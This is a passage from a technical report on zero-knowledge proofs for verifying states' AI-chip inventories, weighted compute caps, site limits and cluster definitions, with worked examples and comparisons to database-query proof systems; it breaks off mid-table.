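Secrecy matters more than speed when choosing a lookup method. Hafezi and colleagues note that most lookup methods, including Lasso and the original cq, were introduced without zero knowledge, which was left as an extension. An inventory proof needs that extension because without it the messages could leak information about the rows or the tallies, and the tallies alone show how many batches of each type the state owns.

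Lookup arguments also differ in which commitments they can use. cq depends on elliptic curves, which are also the usual groups for Pedersen commitments. LogUp works with hashes too, and the proof systems Stwo and SP1 use it that way. This flexibility became more valuable in late 2026. *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* (kjfriedo) reports that in late October researchers in Bochum published a preprint on a faster attack on elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers. *Prince* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in December the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read new guidance from the US National Security Agency as a sign that 256-bit curves may be broken. That is his inference, not a finding of the agency. If he is right, a prover could open a Pedersen commitment on such a curve to any count, and the parties would need hash-based commitments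 for the inventory as well as for the table.

### Publishing and revising the table

Both sides need to work from exactly the same table, and a hash is a convenient way to name it. But a hash depends on every byte of a file. If one side ends its lines in the Windows style and the other in the Unix style, the same ratings produce different hashes. The agreement therefore has to specify the format exactly. It could, for example, use two bytes for the type number and two for the rating, with the larger byte first and the types in ascending order. In hexadecimal notation, the three-type table is then

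0001 1388 0002 3E80 0003 8CA0

Re-rating type C from 36,000 to 60,000 changes the last two bytes to EA60. A table of 180 types takes 720 bytes. A separate document would list the chip models under each type number, and the parties would hash it too.

A revision could follow these steps:

1. The parties publish the new table, and each side runs a program that checks the format and looks for repeated type numbers.
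2. Each side computes the hash. Both sign a notice with the hash, the version number and the date on which the table takes effect.
3. The prover names the hash and the effective date in its statement, together with the cap and the closing date of the inventory.
4. The verifier recomputes the hash from its own copy and confirms that this version was in force on the closing date.
5. The verifier derives whatever the proof system needs from the same copy. For constants this is the verification key, for public inputs the list of ratings, and for a lookup the table's commitment.

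The last step, in which the verifier builds its side of the check from the table it has just hashed, is easy to forget. Without it, a proof can include the correct hash as a label and still use other ratings. Because the table is public, the circuit does not need to compute the hash, which would take a lot of computation.

An out-of-date table is the most likely error. Suppose the re-rating of type C takes effect on 1 July and the limits stay the same. A proof for 1 August that still uses the old table puts the state's total at 1,042 million, under the cap of 1,200 million, although the correct total is 1,210 million. The proof is mathematically valid, so only the date check exposes the error. The hash that replaces the verifier's challenge should therefore also cover the table's hash.

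Duplicates are more dangerous because the proof system does not detect them. If someone merges the old and new tables carelessly, type C appears with two ratings, 36,000 and 60,000. A lookup shows only that a pair is in the table, so the prover can use the lower rating for every type-C chip. The program in step 1 can prevent this by requiring each type number to be larger than the one before. It can't detect when two type numbers stand for the same chip under different trade names, so people have to check the list of models.

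If the parties deliberately let older chips keep their old rating, type C needs two entries. The table should then have a third column for the purchase period, and the prover should look up the type, period and rating together. Looking up columns separately would be a mistake in any table. In the toy example, separate lookups would accept the false pair of type C and 5,000 because each value appears in its own column.

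If a prover enters a type-C chip as type A, with type A's correct rating, the entry passes any lookup, and only a comparison with the real chips can reveal the substitution.

### Chips that are not in the table

If a state owns 50 chips of a type the table doesn't list, it has no valid pair to enter for them. Under a strict rule, it can't prove anything about its other 77,000 chips until the parties have agreed on a rating. This gives the state an incentive to have new chips rated quickly, but also to leave them out or enter them as a listed type. The rival would also learn from a missing proof that something in the inventory had changed.

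Alternatively, the table can include the default rule for unlisted chips as an extra entry, say type 0, with the highest listed rating. The state can then complete the proof without revealing to the verifier whether it used the default. At a default rating of 36,000, the 158 million the state has left under the cap would allow 4,388 unlisted chips. Under a cap, a prover gains nothing by entering a listed chip as type 0, because that can't lower the total.

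For a ratio such as the 50 percent test, the same default would create a loophole, because a higher rating for domestic chips loosens the limit. If the test adds types together by TPP, an exporter could enter its US sales of H200s as an unlisted type, with a rating of 60,000 instead of 15,840, and send almost four times as many H200s to China. Unlisted domestic chips should therefore count as zero until they have a rating. For caps and site limits, a high default is better than refusal because it keeps the rest of the inventory under verification.

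### Chips with secret specifications

A state may not want to publish the speed of a chip it has developed. It could enter the chip at the default rating. To get a fairer one, it can have a trusted body certify the chip's specifications and then prove that it calculated the rating from them with the agreed formula.

Suppose chip D performs 1,100 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 2,200 trillion with 8-bit numbers and 6,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers. The prover commits to these three speeds, and the certifier signs the commitment. The circuit multiplies each speed by its bit length, which gives 17,600, 17,600 and 24,000 as candidates for the TPP rating. The rating has to be the highest of these, 24,000.

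A circuit has no operation for "the highest", but two conditions together have the same effect. Range proofs show that the rating minus each candidate is not negative, which rules out 17,600 because 17,600 − 24,000 is below zero. A further constraint requires

(*r* − 17,600) × (*r* − 17,600) × (*r* − 24,000) = 0

where *r* is the rating, so *r* must equal one of the candidates. In the circuit, the three candidates are hidden values. For a cap, the range proofs alone would be enough, since a prover gains nothing by choosing a rating that is too high. A ratio needs both conditions.

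The calculation takes well under a hundred constraints, but linking it to the certificate takes more. If the state showed its verifier the signed commitment, it would reveal that it owned a secret chip. The certifier could instead put all certified commitments into a Merkle tree and sign the root. The prover would then show in zero knowledge that its commitment is one of the leaves. With Poseidon, this would take around 4,050 constraints if the tree is similar in size to the one Perry and Zhukov measured. The certifier should add dummy leaves to hide how many secret chips exist.

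The proof covers only the formats in the certificate. If the certificate for chip D omitted 4-bit numbers, the highest candidate would be 17,600 and the rating would be 27 percent too low. Each certificate should therefore have an entry for every format on a fixed list, with a zero for any format the chip doesn't support. Certifying memory size and bandwidth from the start would also be sensible, even if the current formula doesn't use them. The parties could then change the formula without having to certify every secret chip again.

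The certifier must know the chip's specifications and be credible to the rival state, and few bodies meet both conditions. A state's own manufacturer knows the chip best but is hardly independent. A laboratory nominated by the rival would be independent but would learn the secret specifications. The most plausible choice is probably a neutral laboratory or an international inspectorate that both sides accept, which would compare the manufacturer's design documents with tests on sample chips. The January 2026 US rule already gives independent laboratories a similar task, but it requires them to be American, which a rival state would hardly accept.

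If no such body exists, the default rating applies. For 2,000 chips of type D, a default of 36,000 would add 24 million more to the state's weighted total than the certified rating of 24,000. A state with plenty of room under its cap might accept that to keep the specifications entirely to itself.

### What a re-rating can reveal

Weighting creates a leak that a plain chip count doesn't have, because a change in the ratings can reveal how many chips of one type a state holds. Suppose the new table raises type C's rating by 24,000 and changes nothing else, and the state's inventory stays the same. If the state publishes its exact total under both tables, 1,042 million and then 1,210 million, anyone can divide the difference of 168 million by 24,000 and learn that it has exactly 7,000 type-C chips.

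The rival can then subtract type C from the old total, which leaves 790 million for types A and B. If the rival also knows that the state owns 77,000 chips altogether, the other 70,000 must be 30,000 type A and 40,000 type B, because no other combination gives 790 million.

When several ratings change at once, the difference between the totals is

*W*(new) − *W*(old) = Σ (change in *w*(*t*)) × *n*(*t*)

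This is one equation with an unknown count for each re-rated type. In general, *k* unknown counts need *k* independent equations, so a rival would have to wait for several revisions. But chip counts are whole numbers and can't be negative, which can be enough to determine them much sooner. If the revision also raises type B by one point, to 16,001, the new total is 1,210,040,000. Only one inventory fits both totals: 30,000 type A, 40,000 type B and 7,000 type C. The rival can therefore work out all three hidden counts from the two published totals, without knowing the number of chips.

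Rounding the published totals only partly hides the number of type-C chips. The totals in the first example, rounded to the nearest 50 million, would be 1,050 million and 1,200 million. The true difference must then lie between 100 and 200 million, so the rival knows that the state has between 4,167 and 8,333 type-C chips.

A proof that the total is "under the cap" gives the rival an inequality instead of an equation. A huge number of inventories satisfy that inequality, so the rival can't solve for the exact one. The proof still reveals some information. Under the old table, it shows that the state has at most 33,333 type-C chips, the most that fit under 1,200 million at a rating of 36,000. A proof under the new table lowers that maximum to 20,000.

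In the example, however, the state can't give the second proof. By itself, this failure shows only that the state owns at least one type-C chip. But a rival that had estimated the old total at 1,042 million from other sources could conclude that the re-rating added over 158 million, and therefore that the state has at least 6,584 type-C chips.

The verifier must also not choose the cap. If it could ask for proofs against any limit, it could halve the possible range with each answer and find the exact total after at most 31 questions. By doing this under both tables, it could find both totals and use their difference to work out that there are 7,000 type-C chips. An agreement should therefore fix the caps in advance and require one proof per reporting date, under the table in force on that date.

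## Proving limits on every site and on the largest one

An overall cap requires a single sum, while a site limit requires one for every facility. A limit on the largest site can be proved in the same way as a limit on every site. No site's total exceeds the largest, so "the largest site is at most 700 million" and "every site is at most 700 million" are the same claim. The prover therefore doesn't need to find the largest of the hidden totals first.

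The prover can therefore show that the room left under the limit is not negative at each site, without computing a maximum. In the three-site example, this room is 440 million at Site 1, 40 million at Site 2 and 578 million at Site 3. The verifier doesn't learn these figures or which site is the largest. A limit on the largest cluster works the same way once the parties have agreed on which chips form a cluster.

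### When the exact maximum matters

Some rules depend on the size of the largest site. Instead of a fixed limit, the parties might agree that no new site may be more than 10 percent larger than a party's largest existing one. Each state would commit to a hidden number *m* as the size of its largest site, and its limit for new sites would be 1.1 × *m*. If states only had to prove that every site is at most *m*, one whose largest site is 660 million could commit to 900 million and build a new site of 990 million, although the rule allows only 726 million.

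The state can prove the exact maximum with the same two conditions as for the rating of a secret chip. Range proofs show that every site is at most *m*, and a constraint, here in millions, makes *m* equal to one of the site totals:

(*m* − 260) × (*m* − 660) × (*m* − 122) = 0

Only 660 meets both conditions. The state can avoid using a circuit with an either-or proof, a standard technique for showing that one of several commitments hides a zero without revealing which.

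As before, the range proofs alone are enough if a larger *m* can only hurt the state, for example because it brings more inspections.

Another way to find a maximum is to sort the hidden values and take the last one, as *PoneglyphDB* (Gu, Fang and Nawab, 2024) does in its system for proving answers to database queries. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) extends the idea to the first *k* entries of a sorted list. This would suit an agreement that limits the combined total of, say, a party's five largest sites.

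### One set of commitments per site

With Pedersen commitments, the state publishes one commitment for each chip type at each site, nine in all. The verifier raises each commitment to the power of its chip type's rating, then multiplies the results for each site to get *K*(1), *K*(2) and *K*(3), the commitments to the three site totals. It divides *g*^700,000,000 by each of these, and the state gives a range proof for each hidden difference between 700 million and a site total. Multiplying all three site commitments gives a commitment to the national total of 1,042 million, so the same nine commitments also work for the cap.

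Using the same commitments for both claims prevents a simple fraud. Suppose the state adds 5,000 type-B chips at Site 2. Its overall total rises to 1,122 million, still under the cap, but Site 2's total rises to 740 million, over the site limit. With separate commitments, the state could prove the cap from its true figures and the site limit from figures that place the new chips at Site 1. It could later show an inspector whichever record matched the site being inspected. With one set of commitments, either the proof for Site 2 fails or the state's only record of Site 2 omits 5,000 chips that an inspector would find there.

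One Bulletproofs range proof can cover the nine counts, the three site differences and the difference for the cap. The prover pads these 13 values to 16, and the proof takes 864 bytes by the size formula given earlier.

This method becomes wasteful for a larger state. With 100 sites and a table of 180 types, the state would have to publish 18,000 commitments, or 576 kilobytes, and nearly all of them would hide a zero. The range proof would still take only 1,568 bytes, but generating it would take about three minutes at the speed Gopalakrishna measured.

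### One hidden list of rows

A circuit can work on a shorter list that has one row for each batch of chips, with the site number, the type and the count. The state commits to this list in any order, for example the order in which it bought the chips. To add up each site, the prover makes a second, sorted copy in which the rows of each site are next to each other. Gu and colleagues use this design for sums by group, and for the example it gives:

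| Site | Type | Count | Contribution (million) | Same site as the row above (*b*) | Running sum (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | B | 10,000 | 160 | 1 | 260 |
| 2 | B | 30,000 | 480 | 0 | 480 |
| 2 | C | 5,000 | 180 | 1 | 660 |
| 3 | A | 10,000 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 3 | C | 2,000 | 72 | 1 | 122 |

The contribution is the count times the rating, which the circuit looks up in the agreed table. The running sum restarts at each new site, so the last row of each site contains that site's total.

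The prover sorts the list outside the circuit and proves only that the result is correct. This saves work, as Li, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *ZKSQL*, an earlier system for database queries. The number of steps in a practical sorting circuit for *n* rows grows like *n* × (log *n*)², while the number needed to check a sorted copy is proportional to *n*. *V3DB* (2026), which proves the results of database searches, moves sorting out of the circuit for the same reason.

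To show that the sorted copy contains exactly the committed rows, the prover uses a *permutation check*. The check first folds each row into a single number, as in the lookup argument. We again work modulo 101, with counts in thousands and types numbered 1 to 3. If the random folding number is 3, each row becomes site + 3 × type + 9 × count, and the six rows fold to 83, 97, 76, 56, 96 and 30.

The verifier then sends another random number, say 100. The prover subtracts each folded row from 100 to get 17, 3, 24, 44, 4 and 70, then multiplies these results. The product leaves a remainder of 77, regardless of the order of the rows. If the sorted copy listed only 1,000 type-C chips at Site 2 instead of 5,000, that row would fold to 20 and the remainder would be 39.

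As in the lookup argument, the prover must commit to both lists first. The probability that two different lists of folded rows give the same product is then at most the number of rows divided by the size of the number system. In the toy example, this bound is 6 in 101. Li and colleagues use a system with 2^128 elements, where the bound for 77,000 rows would be about 1 in 4 × 10^33.

The permutation check alone would accept the rows in any order. A prover could place Site 1's rows between the two rows of Site 2, and the running sum would restart in the middle of Site 2. The circuit therefore also has to prove that the site numbers never decrease, with a range check on the difference between each row's site number and the next.

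### Forcing the running sum to restart correctly

In the table, *b* is 1 if a row belongs to the same site as the row above it and 0 otherwise. The new running sum is the row's contribution plus *b* times the previous running sum.

The prover supplies *b*, so the circuit has to force the right value. Otherwise, the prover could turn the limit on each site into a limit on each row. For example, the state could hide the expansion of Site 2, whose two rows would contribute 560 million and 180 million, for a true total of 740 million. Setting *b* to 0 in the second row would restart the sum and produce two figures under the 700 million limit.

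Gu and colleagues prevent this with two constraints. Let *δ* be the site number in a row minus the site number in the row above, and let *p* be an extra number from the prover:

*b* × *δ* = 0

*b* = 1 − *δ* × *p*

If the two rows belong to the same site, *δ* is 0 and the second constraint forces *b* to be 1. If they belong to different sites, the first constraint forces *b* to be 0, and the prover satisfies the second by choosing *p* = 1 ÷ *δ*.

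The site limit applies to the running sum in the last row of each site, but the circuit must have the same shape for every inventory, so it can't include range checks only where sites end. The simplest solution is to check the running sum in every row. This doesn't make the limit stricter, because the counts are never negative and so no earlier row of a site can have a larger sum than its last row. It requires 77,000 checks for an inventory with one row per chip.

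### Site totals without a sorted copy

*VerfGraph* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system for proving queries about networks, uses a method that avoids most of these checks. The method proves how often each value occurs in a hidden list with sums of fractions, as LogUp does. Putting each row's contribution in the numerator extends it from counts to weighted sums.

The prover adds a short table with one row per site, which contains the site's number and its claimed total. The circuit checks that

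Σ contribution ÷ (*x* − site), over all batches, = Σ total ÷ (*x* − site), over all sites

where *x* is a random number. With *x* = 5, the divisors for the three sites are 4, 3 and 2, and ordinary arithmetic is enough. In millions, the six batches give 25 + 40 + 160 + 60 + 25 + 36 = 346. The site table gives 65 + 220 + 61, which is also 346. If the state shifted 80 million from Site 2 to Site 1 in the site table, that side would come to about 339.

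The prover could still try to list Site 2 twice, with totals of 480 million and 180 million, because 160 + 60 is also 220. Ma and colleagues rule out duplicates by requiring the values in the short table to increase strictly from row to row.

Each batch's count still needs its own range check, but the checks on the order and on the site limit now cover one row per site instead of one per batch. Ma and colleagues describe range checks as a major bottleneck. Their method is probably better for an inventory with many more batches than sites. The national total is the sum of the site table's last column, so the circuit can check the cap using the same figures.

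### Hiding the number of sites

The number of commitment sets, or the length of the site table, would reveal how many sites the state has. To hide this number, the state can add dummy sites. For example, it could publish commitments for 64 sites, of which 61 contain only zeros. In the site table, it adds unused site numbers, each with a total of zero, just as it pads the list with empty batches. A dummy site passes every upper limit and adds nothing to the national total.

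The padded size still gives the verifier an upper bound on the number of sites, and a change in it reveals more. If the state raised its padded size from 64 to 128 between two declarations, its rival would suspect that it now had more than 64 sites. The agreement should therefore fix one padded size for all parties, with plenty of room for growth, and do the same for the number of batches.

When Li and colleagues compared their system with a version that revealed the sizes of its intermediate results, padding made one query 12 times slower and another 10.5 times slower. Both queries combined several tables, and each combination could have produced many more rows than it did. A query that mainly added up figures by group ran at about the same speed with and without padding. An inventory resembles that query, so its running time should depend mostly on the padded length of the list.

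Padding also prevents the verifier from comparing the number of declared sites with the number of data centres in satellite images. A state could enter Site 2 as two sites of 480 million and 180 million, and the padded table would look the same. Large data centres are hard to conceal, so it may be wiser to publish the number of large sites and use dummies only for small ones.

### Limits on a site's share

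Site 2 has 660 of the state's 1,042 million, or 63.3 percent, so it passes a limit of 65 percent. Cross-multiplying compares 100 × 660, or 66,000, with 65 × 1,042, or 67,730. The verifier raises the national total's commitment to the power 65 and divides it by *K*(2)^100. The result is a commitment to the difference, 1,730 million, and the state proves that this difference is not negative. The state and the verifier repeat these steps for the other two sites. Their differences are about 42 and 56 billion, which are too large for a range of 32 binary digits, so the proof should use 64.

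As with the 50 percent test, a party could cheat by inventing chips. If the limit were 60 percent, the state would need a total of 1,100 million for Site 2 to pass, which it could reach by declaring 11,600 nonexistent type-A chips at Site 1. A cap on the total limits this kind of cheating because invented chips count toward the cap. Under a cap of 1,200 million, a site with 660 million cannot appear to hold less than 55 percent.

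A share limit also reveals a minimum number of sites, which dummy sites can't hide. A party that proves no site has more than 65 percent of its capacity must have at least two sites, and one that proves a limit of 7 percent per site must have at least 15.

### Different limits for different sites

An agreement might allow 900 million at each site with permanent inspectors and 300 million at each other site. If only Site 2 had permanent inspectors, the state would comply, since Sites 1 and 3 have 260 million and 122 million. When each set of commitments belongs to a named site, the verifier uses that site's limit in the division.

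If the state wants to hide which total belongs to which site, the circuit can look up each site's limit in a table of classes, much as it looks up ratings. The prover must not choose the classes, or it could put every site in the class with the highest limit. The inspectorate could sign a list of site numbers and their classes, and the circuit would check each site against that list.

Some rules offer an alternative, such as "at most 200 million, or on the register of monitored sites". Suppose Sites 1 and 2 are on a public register and Site 3 is not. If the commitments belong to named sites, the state only has to give a range proof for each site that is not on the register. If the site numbers are hidden, the prover supplies a binary digit *d* for each site, which is 1 if the site relies on the register, and the circuit range-checks

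200 million − *W*(*s*) + 2^44 × *d*

where *W*(*s*) is the site's total. If *d* is 0, only a total of at most 200 million passes. If *d* is 1, every total passes, because none can reach 2^44. Gu and colleagues use a similar digit for comparisons whose outcome has to stay hidden.

To stop the prover from setting every *d* to 1, the circuit multiplies each site number by its *d* and looks up the result in the register. The parties have added the entry 0 to the register beforehand. For Sites 1, 2 and 3, the circuit looks up 1, 2 and 0, which are all in the register. If the state set *d* to 1 for Site 3, the circuit would look up 3, which is not in the register, and the proof would fail.

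The verifier learns that every unregistered site has at most 200 million, but not whether the registered sites have more. A state could still list a secret facility's chips under Site 1's number, but an inspector at Site 1 would then find fewer chips than the site's declared total.

### Measurements from database queries

The closest tested counterpart to a site limit is a grouped sum in SQL, the standard database query language. A grouped sum adds up one column separately for each value of another column. Researchers usually test proofs of such queries on TPC-H, a benchmark that imitates a company's order records.

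Li and colleagues ran six TPC-H queries on a database whose main table had 60,000 rows. When a circuit repeated every step of a query, including the sorting, the proofs took between 13 minutes and 35 hours. Having the circuit check sorted copies and similar results, instead of repeating the steps that produced them, made the proof for the slowest query 410 times faster. The query closest to a site limit mainly adds up figures by group and involves little sorting, so its proof became only about twice as fast. All six proofs cost $0.89 in rented computing time. The method requires a live exchange of messages and convinces only the verifier who takes part, so it could work between two rivals but is inconvenient for an agreement with many parties.

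Gu and colleagues' system needs no trusted setup and produces a file that anyone can check. For the same grouped query, it took 180 seconds with 60,000 rows and 683 seconds with 240,000. At that rate, an inventory with a row for each of 77,000 chips would take roughly four minutes. This estimate is crude because the benchmark query computes eight figures per group and an inventory also needs rating lookups.

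Ma and colleagues report much shorter times. Their proof of how often each value occurs in a column took 0.34 seconds with 60,000 rows, and a complete query that includes such a count took 2.5 seconds. To find where the speed comes from, they compared their work with the system in *Zero-Knowledge Verifiable Graph Query Evaluation via Expansion-Centric Operator Decomposition* (2025). On one query with 240,000 rows, that system took 330 seconds. Ma and colleagues' circuits took 182 seconds with the same underlying proof system and 6.7 seconds with a newer one based on hashes, so most of the gain came from the proof system rather than the circuits. The faster proof was longer, at 759 kilobytes instead of 58.

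Namboothiry, Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *TruthTable*, report an average of 55 seconds for TPC-H queries on a million rows. The table compares these results, although the queries and machines differ:

| System | Query | Rows | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Sums and averages by group | 60,000 | 180 s | 617 ms | 8.6 kB |
| Ma and colleagues | Network query with a count | 60,000 | 2.5 s | 19 ms | 566 kB |
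| Ma and colleagues | Network query with a count | 240,000 | 9.9 s | 22 ms | 646 kB |
| Namboothiry and colleagues | Average over TPC-H | 1,000,000 | 55 s | 32 ms | 24 kB |

Some of the newest systems are less relevant than their speed suggests, because proving an answer correct does not automatically hide the data behind it. The abstract of *TruthTable* claims correct answers but not zero knowledge. The same is true of *qedb* (Botta, Bottoni and colleagues, 2025), whose proofs stay the same size however large the database is. *ZK-Proven SQL Queries*, the documentation for Space and Time's commercial service, claims proofs in under three seconds for million-row tables, using graphics processors. That is the vendor's own figure, and much of the service's data comes from public blockchains, so little of it needs hiding.

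An inventory hardly needs such speed, because even a state with 100 sites and five chip types at each would have only 500 batches, far fewer than the rows in any of these tests.

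## Deciding which chips form one site or cluster

A site limit means little if the prover can decide where one site ends and the next begins. Under a limit of 500 million, Site 2 fails with 660 million, but if the state declares it as two sites of 480 and 180 million, both pass. The state doesn't have to move any chips, and its proof for the cap still works. An agreement therefore needs a rule for when two groups of chips count together, and the rule has to be exact enough to encode in a circuit.

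### Definitions by space and by links

Four texts show the main options:

| Text | Capacity threshold | Roughly, in H100s | What makes the chips one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| US "supercomputer" definition (2022) | 100 petaflops (64-bit) or 200 petaflops (32-bit) | 1,500 | They fit within 41,600 cubic feet |
| US executive order (2023) | 10^20 operations per second | 50,000 to 101,000 | They are in one data centre, and links over 100 Gbit/s connect them |
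| Proposed US reporting rule (2024) | More than 10^20 operations per second | 50,000 to 101,000 | Links over 300 Gbit/s connect them |
| MIRI's draft treaty (2025) | More than 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | They are in one place, or links over 25 Gbit/s connect them, or they are networked to work together |

The first definition dates from October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to restrict exports for supercomputers in China. It counts everything within a space of 41,600 cubic feet, so new labels make no difference. BIS's *Part 772*, the list of definitions in the export regulations, explains that this volume corresponds to 6,400 square feet of floor covered with racks 6.5 feet high, which is room for 400 racks. The space may include empty floor between racks and adjacent floors of a building.

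However, the definition limits a cluster's density more than its size. An H100 performs about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so roughly 1,500 of them reach the threshold. An owner of 77,000 H100s could spread them over about 31,000 square metres, the area of four or five football pitches, so that no space of the specified size contained enough to reach the threshold, and still connect them all with optical fibre. The definition does refer to a "system", meaning equipment that operates together, but it sets no minimum speed for the links.

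Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, defines a cluster partly by the links between its machines (Federal Register, 2023). It uses this definition to identify foreign customers of US cloud companies who train large models. The machines must be in a single data centre and "transitively connected". If machine A has a fast link to B and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster, even if no cable runs from A to C. An owner therefore cannot count a well-connected hall as several clusters.

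The order did not specify the bit length of the numbers used in its threshold of 10^20 operations per second, which can change a system's count by a factor of two. Site 2 would have stayed below the threshold either way, with 4.1 × 10^19 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice that on 8-bit numbers. The largest known system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, could perform 2 × 10^20 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). By then the order was no longer in force. A later order (Federal Register, 2025) describes it as "revoked" and directs officials to review every measure taken under it.

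The single-data-centre condition leaves a gap, because two buildings on one campus might count as two data centres. Pilz and colleagues avoid this in their dataset by treating everything on a "contiguous campus" as one system. The Bureau's proposed reporting rule of September 2024, as worded in Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, has no location condition, although it raises the link threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s (Mayer Brown, 2024). This closes the gap, but the rule may cover too much. Large cloud companies connect their data centres with very fast fibre, so a chain of links could make a company's whole network one cluster, unless "data center networking" excludes long-distance cables.

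The strictest definition comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI and drafted the treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agreement in more detail. The agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Parties must register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents so that the coalition can monitor it.

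In the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, chips form one cluster if they meet any one of the three criteria in the table. Three servers with eight H100s each form a registrable cluster if they are in the same building. The two halves of Site 2 would count together because they share a location, regardless of how they are connected. The criterion "networked to perform workloads together" concerns how the owner uses the chips, so a circuit can check it only if the owner declares that use.

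### MIRI's memory threshold

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) describes a weakness in this definition. An evader could train a model on many small groups of chips, or "nodes", each below the threshold and connected only by the ordinary internet. The treaty forbids this, but an inspector who found one node might be unable to prove that it belonged to a network. The problem is worse for chips with a lot of memory. A node of older chips can stay just below 16 H100-equivalents in speed but have three times as much memory as 16 H100s, so it can train a much larger model.

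MIRI's amendment also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. According to the post, this "nearly doubles" an evader's costs and requires five times as many nodes. The full study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026), followed in May. It gives the same fivefold increase in nodes but puts the added cost at roughly 50 percent for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. The post gave no model size for its higher figure, so the two estimates don't necessarily conflict, but the later one is more specific. In June 2026 the treaty text on the book's website still had the old definition.

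Both figures come from a simulator. It assumes that every node trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, after which the nodes average their copies over the internet. This method is called DiLoCo. The simulator counts the operations that all nodes perform and multiplies them by up to four factors:

effective compute = operations × η(interval) × η(compression) × η(copies) × η(sharing)

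The first factor is a loss of 2 to 10 percent because the copies drift apart between averages. The second is 0.99 and accounts for compressing the exchanged data 150-fold. The third, which matters most, ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 because averaging many copies works less well than training a single one. The fourth applies only when a copy is too large for any one node, so several nodes share it. A separate penalty applies to models that are too small for the amount of training they receive, which happens when nodes have little memory.

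Rahman assumes connections of 100 Mbit/s, nodes of at most 16 H100-equivalents and runs of up to 740 days. These are the cheapest results for three thresholds in existing or proposed rules:

| Effective compute (FLOP) | Nodes | Hardware cost | After the adjustment for model size (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

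In the first and last rows, the cheapest nodes already have no more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so the amendment would make evasion more expensive only in the middle of the range.

The last column doesn't support Rahman's conclusion that such networks could produce models as capable as today's best, since 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is about what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, a model from 2023. Rahman considers the adjustment too harsh for moderately overtrained models, but the model in the last row receives 51 times the ideal amount of training for its size. There is also little evidence at that scale. The main factors come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, and the largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The result for 10^24 FLOP is therefore a modest extrapolation, but the result for 10^26 FLOP is close to a guess.

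### How much a site limit still constrains

A site limit of several hundred million TPP allows nodes thousands of times larger than MIRI's, and companies already train models across such sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) write in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that the developers of GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 used several data centres for each model. The developers have not published the distances between them. Demand for electricity is the main reason to expect more training across multiple sites. Pilz and colleagues calculate that the leading system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts if present trends continued, more than any existing industrial site uses. Rahman cites a design by Sevilla and Troynikov that would connect 23 large data centres with 4,800 kilometres of fibre.

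These projects need fast links, so a definition based on links would catch them even where a limit per building would not. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo are harder to catch because they reduce the traffic between chips, by a factor of a thousand or more according to Kryś and colleagues. In Rahman's simulation, an effective 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much at 100 Mbit/s, which is 1/250 of the 25 Gbit/s threshold, as it does in a single cluster.

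The loss also depends on how many pieces the owner has to split the hardware into. In Rahman's results, efficiency is 80 percent with two nodes, 60 percent with seven and 37 percent with 34. A state with three large sites would probably lose about a fifth of its capacity, or less if the sites were well connected. The site limit would make its largest training run slower and more expensive, but only the cap would set a firm bound on it.

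In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) looked for a bandwidth limit low enough to prevent training but high enough to allow inference. On two small servers, ordinary training exchanged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second, while generating text, images and video stayed below 1 megabyte per second. DiLoCo, a low-communication training method, reduced the total traffic of a training run from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. They conclude that a limit of 1 to 10 Mbit/s between nodes withstands basic attempts at evasion, including DiLoCo, but they caution that their prototype is not very realistic.

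Such a limit could work as a physical restriction on the hardware, but it would be useless for defining a cluster, because almost any two sites with an internet connection can exchange 10 Mbit/s. All three sites in the example would then form one cluster of 1,042 million, and the site limit would become a second, lower cap on the total. A threshold between 25 and 100 Gbit/s is more sensible, as long as the parties don't expect it to stop slow training across many sites.

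### Proving a limit on linked clusters

To apply such a definition in zero knowledge, the state commits to two lists. The first has a row for each *unit*, for example one hall, with its weighted total and a cluster label that the state chooses. The second has a row for each pair of connected units, with the combined bandwidth between them. For every link between units *i* and *j*, the circuit requires

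*d* × (label(*i*) − label(*j*)) = 0

where *d* is 1 if the link qualifies. Both ends of a qualifying link must then have the same label. To force the right *d* for a threshold of "over 100 Gbit/s", the circuit range-checks

(1 − *d*) × (100 − *q*)

where *q* is the bandwidth in whole Gbit/s. With *q* = 400 and *d* = 0, the result is −300, and the proof fails. The state could set *d* to 1 for a slow link, but that would only restrict its choice of labels. The circuit looks up each label in the list of units, where every unit number may appear only once, so no unit can have two labels. Each link takes about a dozen constraints and two lookups.

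The circuit then adds up the units under each label, as it did for sites, and checks every sum against the limit. Suppose Site 2 consists of hall 2a with 480 million and hall 2b with 180 million, and a link of 400 Gbit/s connects them. Sites 1 and 3 have a 10 Gbit/s link. The state could try these labels:

| Labels for 1, 2a, 2b and 3 | Link check | Totals by label (million) |
|---|---|---|
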